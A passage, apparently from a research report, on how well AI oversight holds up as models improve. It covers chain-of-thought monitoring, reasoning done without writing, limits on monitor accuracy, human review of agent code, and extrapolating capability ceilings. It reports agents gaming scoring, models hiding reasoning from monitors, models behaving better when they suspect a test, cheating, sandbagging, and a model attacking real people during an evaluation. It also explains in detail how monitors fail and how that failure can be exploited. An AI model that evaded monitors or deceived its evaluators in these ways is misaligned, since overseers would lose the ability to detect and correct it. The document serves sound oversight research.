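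The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so some of this gain may come from fitting the test. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Results on new tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

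Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based partly on the student's own answer, and retrains the student on corrected labels. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but with Sonnet 4 it improved the score by half a point, which is within the margin of error.

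The untrained version of Sonnet 4 showed only slight preferences between the replies in the production data, so the method had little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between two options and did not let the model reason first. Their result fits OpenAI's earlier one, where predicting preferences between real ChatGPT replies was also the hardest task. But the test changed the models, the data and the training system all at once. Running the same method on the production data with students of several sizes between 4 billion parameters and Sonnet 4 would help to show whether it stops working above some level of capability or just doesn't suit that kind of data.

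## What limits monitoring as models improve

Debate and weak-to-strong supervision mostly shape what a model learns in training. Monitoring has to work after training, while the model is acting, using only the evidence the model leaves behind. How capable a model can become before monitoring stops being effective depends partly on the monitor and partly on how much of the model's reasoning and behaviour stays visible as it improves.

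### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor reads one or more of an agent's actions, outputs and chain of thought, and gives each transcript a suspicion score. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless work. A monitor that flagged everything would detect all misconduct, so researchers first choose a false-alarm rate, then compare how much misconduct each monitor detects at that rate.

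*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis, compares monitoring with and without access to agents' chains of thought. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, acted as monitors and judged transcripts of agents that might have been working on a secret harmful task. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, GPT-5.5 caught 56% of the harmful transcripts from actions alone and Astra caught 54%. When they could also read the chains of thought, both caught 99%.

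Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% can be too high. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The better monitor catches 99 of them but also raises about 15,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 is real. If staff can review only 1,500 alarms, the company has to cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.15%, and at that setting the monitor will catch fewer harmful transcripts. The required reliability must therefore specify both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and the capability ceiling for one pair of rates is weak evidence about the ceiling for another.

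The scores also depend on knowing which transcripts are harmful. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that this is often hard to tell from a model's actions, and that researchers' rules of thumb produce labelling errors. If 2% of the transcripts marked harmful are in fact harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 2%. The tests can also be too small to establish high reliability. The prototype in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) had six main tasks, which take people two minutes to four hours.

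### The ceiling on reading a model's reasoning

The difference between 54% and 99% shows how much a monitor can gain from written reasoning. But a model can also reason without writing anything down, as a person does in mental arithmetic. It has to write out intermediate steps and work from them only when a task is too hard to do this way, and a monitor can then read the same steps. On easier tasks, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model did no other reasoning.

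*Chain of Thought Monitorability* partly bases its case for monitoring on models' need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. This implies that monitoring is most dependable for tasks the model cannot do without writing, and that it reaches its limit when the model can carry out the kinds of misconduct the developer is worried about without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a harmful plan takes half an hour of thought. A model that can do only six minutes' worth of thinking without writing would have to put much of the planning into text. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth might still write the plan down out of habit, but the developer could no longer rely on it doing so.

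Researchers use a version of METR's time horizon to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They tell the model to answer immediately, check that it produced no reasoning text, and estimate how long a skilled person would need for the problems it gets right half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (December 2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics and found that this horizon was doubling every nine months.

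AISI's tests in December 2026 found a much larger jump. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The earlier models AISI tested reached about six minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the model answers in far less time. Greenblatt's trend would not have reached 40 minutes until about mid-2028, although AISI's problems and Greenblatt's may not be equally hard.

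The September analysis gave a similar but much less certain figure. The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that unwritten horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. They now think Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes and could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. Their main fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. This cut the estimate to 19 minutes. A reader objected that the fitted curve gave no reason to assume zeros. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to tasks a model has already mastered isn't informative either, and that they need longer tasks.

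Results on mathematics may also be a poor predictor of results on other kinds of thinking. Astra's unwritten horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle. It is unclear where planning a harmful act would fall between these. Astra's unwritten accuracy on open-ended problems about strategic scheming was 85%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5, which suggests that the gains extend beyond mathematics.

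A 50% horizon is also the wrong point on the curve for a safety argument. A developer who wants to rely on a model's need to write out its reasoning has to know which tasks the model almost never completes without doing so. The September fit puts Astra's 80% horizon at 1.5 minutes, about 12 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Because the curve is symmetrical in multiples of time, it also implies that Astra would succeed one time in five on problems 12 times longer than its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. This figure is only an illustration, since that end of the curve depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks, but models can clearly sometimes complete tasks much longer than their 50% horizon without writing out their reasoning.

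Readers of the analysis disagreed about what a horizon of this length means for oversight. One argued that a few minutes of unwritten thought is plenty for deciding to misbehave, and that a model on a long task can have such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that even an hour is too little for serious long-term planning against competent monitoring, but doubted that developers' monitoring is competent. The answer depends on whether harmful plans can be broken into short pieces. If they can, monitoring stops being effective at a much lower capability level than the length of the whole plan would suggest.

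### Which supports are weakening

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarised the institute's forecast for three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor, the lead researcher, personally thought oversight was still fairly good. Developers could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad and find goals that researchers had planted in a model as a test. But Taylor suspected that these were easy conditions for oversight. The main threats were that models were getting better at subverting oversight, becoming more aware of their own situation, and taking on tasks that people find harder to understand.

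By December, Taylor and colleagues had measurements to compare with the forecast. Besides the rise in unwritten reasoning, 凤凰网 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test, monitors that read only actions also missed a clearly larger share of misconduct by recent models than by earlier ones. That share excludes runs in which a model refused to misbehave (64% of runs for one model), so it measures what models can do when they try. AISI gave no figures for how often they try in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

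OpenAI's findings are similar. Earlier in 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker, then all at the company, judged that models had too little control over their chains of thought to pose a major risk to monitoring. They proposed tracking this control as an early warning. OpenAI later reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and had more control over its chain of thought.

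Some of this decline comes with greater capability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text in the first stage of training, which is the basic way models become more capable. Certain changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call the measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up.

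Developers can do more about architecture and later training than about the first of these causes, though doing so has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in January in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could leave developers unable to monitor models' reasoning this way. It also gave an example of two safety measures that conflict. Process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may make the model safer, but it may require training the chain of thought and so make that chain less trustworthy as evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to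 evaluate and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice now has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

### When the evidence is missing

A monitor can also fail because good and bad behaviour look the same in the evidence it sees. *The Oversight Gap* studies an AI service that holds personal data for many customers. The monitor reads one exchange and decides whether the service has given a customer somebody else's data. If the reply contains a plausible delivery address, nothing in the exchange shows whose address it is, so a more intelligent monitor would do no better.

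The paper expresses the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases that a monitor blocks and the share of good cases that it approves:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how differently good and bad behaviour show up in the evidence, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look the same. Any monitor in effect picks a set of transcripts to approve. Its balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between how often good behaviour and how often bad behaviour produces a transcript in that set. TV is by definition the largest difference that any set can give, so no monitor's balanced accuracy can exceed ½ + TV/2.

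Suppose a monitor can tell only whether a transcript looks routine, unusual or alarming.

| How the transcript looks | Harmless agent, actions only | Harmful agent, actions only | Harmless agent, with reasoning | Harmful agent, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Unusual | 25% | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| Alarming | 5% | 30% | 2% | 60% |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the two kinds of agent. For actions alone, it is half of 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30, so no monitor can exceed 65% average accuracy across the two kinds. The best rule is to block everything that isn't routine, which stops 60% of harmful agents and approves 70% of harmless ones. When the monitor also sees the agents' reasoning, TV rises to 0.80 and the limit to 90%. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down,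 TV falls back towards 0.30 and the limit towards 65%.

Rearranging the formula shows that a monitor's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed TV. The monitors that caught 99% of harmful transcripts with 1.5% false alarms therefore show that TV was at least 0.975 in that test. Astra's 54% from actions alone shows only that TV was at least 0.525. The shortfall could come from missing evidence or from evidence that the monitor failed to use. GPT-5.5 did about as well despite being much weaker on many other tasks, which suggests that evidence was missing. However, both models had to give their verdicts without writing any reasoning, and might have done better if they had reasoned first.

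### When the monitor doesn't know what to compare

A monitor that fails to use the evidence can fall far short of the limit. In the test of the nine language models described earlier, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group when the customer had asked for an address, so TV was 1. The models still fell 30 to 49 points short.

Adding a sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average score of seven of these models from 58.9% to 83.8%. This closed 61% of the gap and left 16 points that the paper does not explain. The scores of 99.7% and 100% came from other experiments, in which the monitors also had a second value to compare. In Elo terms, the sentence alone added about 220 points, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that 99.7% accuracy would imply.

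Those other experiments used leaks that looked entirely plausible, so TV was 0 for a monitor that saw only one exchange. The researchers varied what else the monitor had and whether it had an explicit rule for comparing values.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a second run with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
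| The exchange and the true value on file | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had the rule but had to imagine the second run. Their imagined run matched the real one 1.2% of the time, and when it didn't match, they had usually repeated the value they were shown. With real evidence but no rule, they did better than chance but didn't use most of the evidence, so they needed both the evidence and the rule.

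A better monitor would also have scored 50%, but a developer who saw only the top row might conclude that the overseen model had passed the monitor's ceiling and start looking for one. A developer who treats every failure as a capability ceiling risks replacing the monitor when that cannot help, and when re-running the task or writing a clearer rule would. If a simple program can do the job from the same evidence, the evidence is sufficient and the problem is how the monitor uses it.

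Capability may still matter more than these results suggest. The models tested go up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may find the right check without being told. More importantly, the researchers could tell the monitors what to compare because they had planted the leaks. When a more capable model does something its developer did not expect, much of the overseer's job is working out what to compare, and a weaker overseer may well be worse at it.

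Telling the monitor to compare everything does not avoid this problem. When a leak could also appear in a detail mentioned in passing, monitors that compared only the requested field caught 1.4% of the leaks in that detail. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4%, but they also flagged 75.7% of harmless exchanges, since two honest replies rarely match word for word. A good rule also does not carry over reliably from one problem to another. When the same approach was applied to sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, monitors with a second run and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

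### How well people check an agent's work

Monitors often pass their alarms to people, and for many agents the user is the only overseer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

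Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so their ratings would have given a developer very little information about whether the code worked.

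In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in only 35 did their tests produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. As with the AI monitors, success depended on choosing the right comparison.

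The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on repairs. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative when compared with their usual ratings. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people.

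A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious fault, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who sees one real alarm in 150 works in nearly the worst conditions for noticing it.

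The overall success rate of 39% is not a general figure for human oversight. It ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. But real agents produce far more code than these participants had to read, and a capable model trying to hide a fault would presumably choose one that is hard to find.

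### Whether better monitors can keep pace

The September analysis gives some evidence that AI monitors will improve along with the models they watch. As a monitor, Astra caught 73% of cases of a model deliberately underperforming, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. It also caught all the sabotage in a set of coding tasks, while GPT-5.5 caught 90%. But the two did equally well when judging agents by their actions alone. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.5 at detecting tampering with training data, 53% to 66%, though with only 36 examples the difference could easily be chance.

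A better monitor helps if the current one overlooks evidence, but only up to the limit set by TV. Past that limit, only more evidence will help. Monitors that read the chain of thought already caught 99% of harmful transcripts in the September test, so a better monitor could catch few more, but detection could drop sharply if the reasoning disappears.

Improvements in unwritten reasoning also probably favour the overseen model, even when the monitor improves equally. An overseen model that can reason without writing gives its monitor less to read. The same ability makes the monitor faster, but the monitor benefits less because it can write its reasoning down anyway.

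Some methods give the monitor more evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, made the model easier to monitor. It also found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance while giving the monitor more to read. This swap uses more compute in total, and it works only while a smaller model can still do the job.

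Monitoring is also becoming more expensive. When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model calls tools, partly because monitorability had fallen. OpenAI says this uses a significant amount of compute. A developer can run out of money for monitoring while there are still ways to improve it.

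## Whether a measured range holds for the next model

A developer needs to know an oversight technique's capability limit before building a model that exceeds it, but all its measurements come from models it already has. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, changed its research agenda partly for this reason. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts research on how training trends shape later models ahead of evaluations of current ones, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

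### Scoring oversight against experts

Scoring an overseer requires knowing the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) gets them from specialists. It uses tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. Non-specialists work on the tasks with a model's help, and the researchers mark their answers against the specialists'. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model is positioned between the two groups of people.

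In the 2022 experiment, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, the exam described earlier, and from QuALITY, a reading test, under a time limit. They did substantially better than they did alone and better than the assistant alone. The second comparison is the important one for oversight because someone who copied every answer from a more knowledgeable assistant would beat their own unaided score but not the assistant's.

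Suppose non-specialists score 50%, the model 65%, the two together 78% and specialists 90%. The model's help is worth having, but a developer that needs 85% should still count 78% as a failure. The developer could repeat the experiment with stronger models to find where the combined score first reaches 85% and whether it later drops below that.

That works only while specialists are better than the model. Once they aren't, a disagreement between the specialists and the model could be either side's mistake, and the researchers have no reliable answers to check against. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this loss of ground truth is what makes overseeing systems smarter than their overseers so hard. As long as people can tell whether a transcript contains a problem, they can fix it and check again. Hubinger wrote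 in late 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reading their work, and needed AI help mainly because there was so much of it. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

One partial substitute for an expert, available in mathematics, is a program that checks the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude spent 11 days writing a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. People can trust such a proof without matching the model's ability, although someone must confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Most of what overseers judge, such as whether a safety plan is adequate, has no such checker.

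Researchers can also train a model to have a particular hidden flaw, then test whether an overseer finds it. Hubinger expects such models, called model organisms, to supply the strongest evidence that a way of training future models is safe. But researchers can build in only the flaws they have thought of.

A third option is to weaken the overseer instead of strengthening the model, and to use questions that experts can still answer, as the experiments on weak judges and weak supervisors did. These experiments can show how well oversight works when the model is more capable than the overseer, but their results, like measurements of performance gap recovered (PGR), come only from tasks with known answers.

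Hubinger also hopes to read models' internal activity directly. A more capable model can be better at faking good behavior during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the fact that it is faking. Methods for reading that activity also need to be validated, which for now mostly means testing them on deliberately planted flaws.

### What a clean record proves

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, even with a perfect answer key. Suppose an overseer succeeds in all of 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

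If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that failures occur less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 tests, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. An overseer that reviews a million code changes a day could meet that standard and still get nearly 100 wrong every day.

Few developers can write 30,000 substantially different tests. A team might instead write 300 scenarios and make 100 variants of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.1, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones by the formula used earlier for correlated judges, and the bound is about 1 in 900. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows that a monitor's score also depends on how demanding the test is.

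Neither bound applies to the next model. The calculation generalises from the sampled tests to other cases of the same kind, with the same overseer and the same overseen model. A new model may have an ability that makes a class of failures possible for the first time, and even knowing its predecessor's failure rate exactly would not show how often those failures will happen.

A developer might treat each generation of models as one test of the technique. If oversight has worked for five generations in a row, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that it fails for any one generation. Even that weak bound assumes the generations are random draws from a single pool, but each is more capable than the last. Confidence about the next model therefore has to come from a trend or from an understanding of why the technique works.

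### Three measurements and four ceilings

In a hypothetical case, a monitor catches 99% of misconduct by a model with a one-hour time horizon, 98% at two hours and 96% at four hours. The developer requires 90%, so it fits a straight line to the results and extends the line to 90%.

Whether a measured range holds for the next model depends on the units. The developer can plot the success rate as a percentage or as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which the Elo formula uses), and capability in hours or in doublings of hours.

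| Measure of success | Measure of capability | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Hours | 6 hours |
| Percentage | Hours | 10 hours |
| Log-odds | Doublings | 10.5 hours |
| Percentage | Doublings | 69 hours |

All four lines pass within about a third of a percentage point of every measurement. With 1,000 tests per model, random error would be at least about that large, so the data cannot show which line is right. If time horizons double every four months, the developer's models will reach the ceiling in between ten weeks and sixteen months. The 69-hour estimate is the hardest to believe, because a falling line in percentages eventually drops below zero, but the three measurements don't exclude it.

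The true relationship may not be a straight line on any of these scales. A sudden drop, like the plateaus in Engels and colleagues' curves, is hard to predict until some model has reached it. For example, a monitor that relies on models having to write out their harmful plans might catch 99% of misconduct by models that can think for one, three or six minutes without writing anything down. Because those scores are flat, they can't be used to predict how well the monitor will work after a jump like the one to GPT-6 Astra's 40 minutes.

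Uneven abilities can also move the ceiling. A developer might put the ceiling for its code monitor at a general rating of 1,400 and expect its next model to reach 1,350. But if it trains that model heavily on security work, the model may be as good at hiding faults as would be expected from the old trend at a rating of 1,450. Oversight would then fail even though the model's general rating was below the ceiling. The developer could avoid this by plotting the monitor's success against skill at hiding faults, but it cannot measure that skill until it has at least an early version of the new model.

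### Models that suspect a test

All these estimates assume that models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use, which is increasingly doubtful. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases in one test, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Even so, the figure leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise. At that rate, about 12 of 300 tests would show no sign of the thought. Passing all 12 would bound the failure rate at 22%, compared with 1% for passing all 300. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 12 without writing it down.

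Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions of being tested by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, an AI judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit scores. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the test as a game might look less safe.

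*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer that had checked Fable 5.1 would have concluded that telling models about a test hardly matters, which would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

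Knowing about a monitor may have a similar effect. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored. Apollo Research also expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding their suspicions.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions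 a simulation. A developer estimating a ceiling should count test failures almost in full, but give successes less weight as models get better at recognising tests.

### Gradual decline or sudden failure

If oversight gets worse gradually, a developer does not need to know the exact ceiling, because it will see the decline and stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety relies on an assumption of this kind, called approximate continuity, that modest increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in general capability. Researchers could then test safeguards on models slightly weaker than the ones the safeguards will have to handle. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, so developers might have only weeks of warning.

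Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the conclusion. They argue that models unable to overpower their overseers differ decisively from models that can. Safeguards are tested only on the first kind, and if one fails on the second, people may be unable to repair it.

Hubinger's worry applies even if capability rises smoothly. The misaligned models that researchers have caught so far were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions in their chains of thought or misbehaved openly. More capable models should be better at hiding misalignment. A developer could then lose its ability to tell good behaviour from bad while the measurements it relies on for a warning still look fine.

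Oversight can also decline gradually while misconduct appears suddenly. Suppose a monitor would catch 99% of misconduct by one model, then 97%, 94% and 89% for the next three. Suppose also that all four models are misaligned but misbehave only if they think they have at least a 10% chance of getting away with it. Only the fourth would misbehave. A developer that counted incidents would see none until that model, but one that regularly tested the monitor on planted misconduct would see the decline from the start. Low incident rates are therefore poor evidence that a ceiling is far away.

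A common hope is that each generation of models will oversee the next, as in the chains of overseers described earlier. Whether the capability gaps between generations are growing depends on the scale used to measure capability, so it is more useful to compare how often each generation succeeds at overseeing its successor. If that success rate doesn't fall from one generation to the next, any growth in the gaps is not harming the technique.

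A run of models that pass their tests does little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect passes below the ceiling. Forecasts made before testing each new model are more informative. A developer could write down the expected success rate and a margin of error. Gradual decline would be better supported if results for several generations in a row fell within that margin and minor failures appeared before serious ones. Results that repeatedly fell below the margin would favour the other view, as would a serious failure in a model that had passed every test, or internal evidence of deception in a model whose behaviour looked good.

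The evidence from 2026 on whether oversight fails gradually is mixed. AISI forecast a decline in monitorability in May and had measured it by December. Gradual failure would give this kind of warning, though some of the decline came faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The monitoring gave Anthropic a chance to respond, which supports the view that oversight fails gradually, but the review before wider use had missed the problem.

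Developers could also study the question by deliberately exceeding a technique's ceiling. They could have older, weaker monitors watch a current model on tasks with known answers, see whether the monitors' success falls steadily or collapses, and check whether results from smaller capability gaps would have predicted that pattern. This would reveal little about ceilings that depend only on the overseen model, such as the point at which it no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

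### Setting a margin

A developer should stop relying on the technique some way below its estimated ceiling. The margin has to cover error in the estimate and growth in capability before the next test.

In the hypothetical case above, the most cautious line gives a ceiling of 6 hours. Suppose the developer has tested its method on old monitors whose ceilings newer models have since passed, and the method overestimated those ceilings by up to half a doubling. If the developer retests every month and time horizons double every four months, it should allow another quarter of a doubling for growth between tests. The limit is then 6 ÷ 2<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 3.6 hours.

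The developer's four-hour model is already past that limit, even though the monitor still catches 96% of its misconduct. The developer could improve the monitor, add another safeguard or look for better evidence about the ceiling. Evidence that the 10.5-hour estimate was right would raise the limit to about 6.2 hours, so extensive testing to find out which line to trust could be worthwhile. The developer should also use a cautious figure for the new model's time horizon, because the error bars on such measurements can be wide.

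### When to test again

Testing on a schedule is not enough, because a model can change a great deal between tests. AISI suggests testing again when a model exceeds the previous best on general capability benchmarks, when the system changes significantly, and when outside developments let users draw new abilities out of it. Significant changes include new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

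Developers should also retest an oversight technique when the overseer changes or when anything the technique depends on changes sharply. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that independent evaluators can track how monitorable their models are. A developer could set a threshold on each indicator that triggers a retest. A threshold on how long a model can reason without writing would have triggered one for GPT-6 Astra, regardless of its general capability score.

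These triggers need to apply during development as well as at release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise when developers use models internally, often long before the public gets them. Testing only the finished model would be too late to catch those risks.

### Outside tests of monitoring claims

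A developer that sets its own margin has an interest in keeping it small. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators, working inside the company with employee-like access, try to verify or falsify them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to the monitors that watch a developer's own AI agents. Its six safety claims include that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating inside the company without authorisation, and are themselves trusted.

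Coverage limits how much misconduct a monitor can catch. A monitor that catches 99% of the misconduct in the work it reviews, but reviews only 90% of agents' work, catches about 89% overall. That is below the 90% requirement in the example, and improving the monitor without increasing its coverage could not raise the total above 90%. The claim about trust is necessary because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Developers have to renew the evidence for that claim whenever a new model becomes the monitor.

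A capability range belongs in the claim about detection. In the example, the developer could claim that, at a stated false-alarm rate, its monitor catches at least 90% of specified kinds of misconduct by agents with time horizons up to 3.6 hours. An evaluator could try to falsify that claim, and it would lapse as soon as the developer had a more capable agent. The claim should cover human reviewers as well as the monitoring software. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which reviewers examine what the monitor flags, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond, so misconduct can also get through if they dismiss a correct alarm.

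The first outside assessments have been small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in March 2026 in which a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes and detailed public reports at least quarterly.

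The more often evaluators test, the more capable a model the developer can safely rely on the monitor to watch. If they tested once a quarter, the margin in the example would have to cover three-quarters of a doubling in time horizon, and the limit would fall from 3.6 hours to 2.5. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger effort at OpenAI, with six people working inside the company for four months. At the example's rate of progress, time horizons would double over those four months, so the evaluators would need to repeat their early tests before they left.

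## Calculating what a technique with a ceiling is worth

A technique that stops working above some level of capability can still be worth having if developers take long enough to reach that level, or if much of the danger comes before it. Simple arithmetic helps estimate both the time and the share of the danger, although most of the inputs to the second estimate are guesses.

### From doublings to months

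In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A technique that works for models with horizons from 4 to 32 hours has a range of three doublings. If a developer's best model is at 4 hours now, the range will last about 11 months at that rate (3 × 3.6). If the best model is already at 16 hours, only one doubling is left.

The older trend would have allowed nearly twice as long. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months.

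| Pace of growth | Doubling time | How long three doublings last |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 trend | 7 months | 21 months |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Half the November pace | 7.2 months | 21.6 months |
| Twice the November pace | 1.8 months | 5.4 months |

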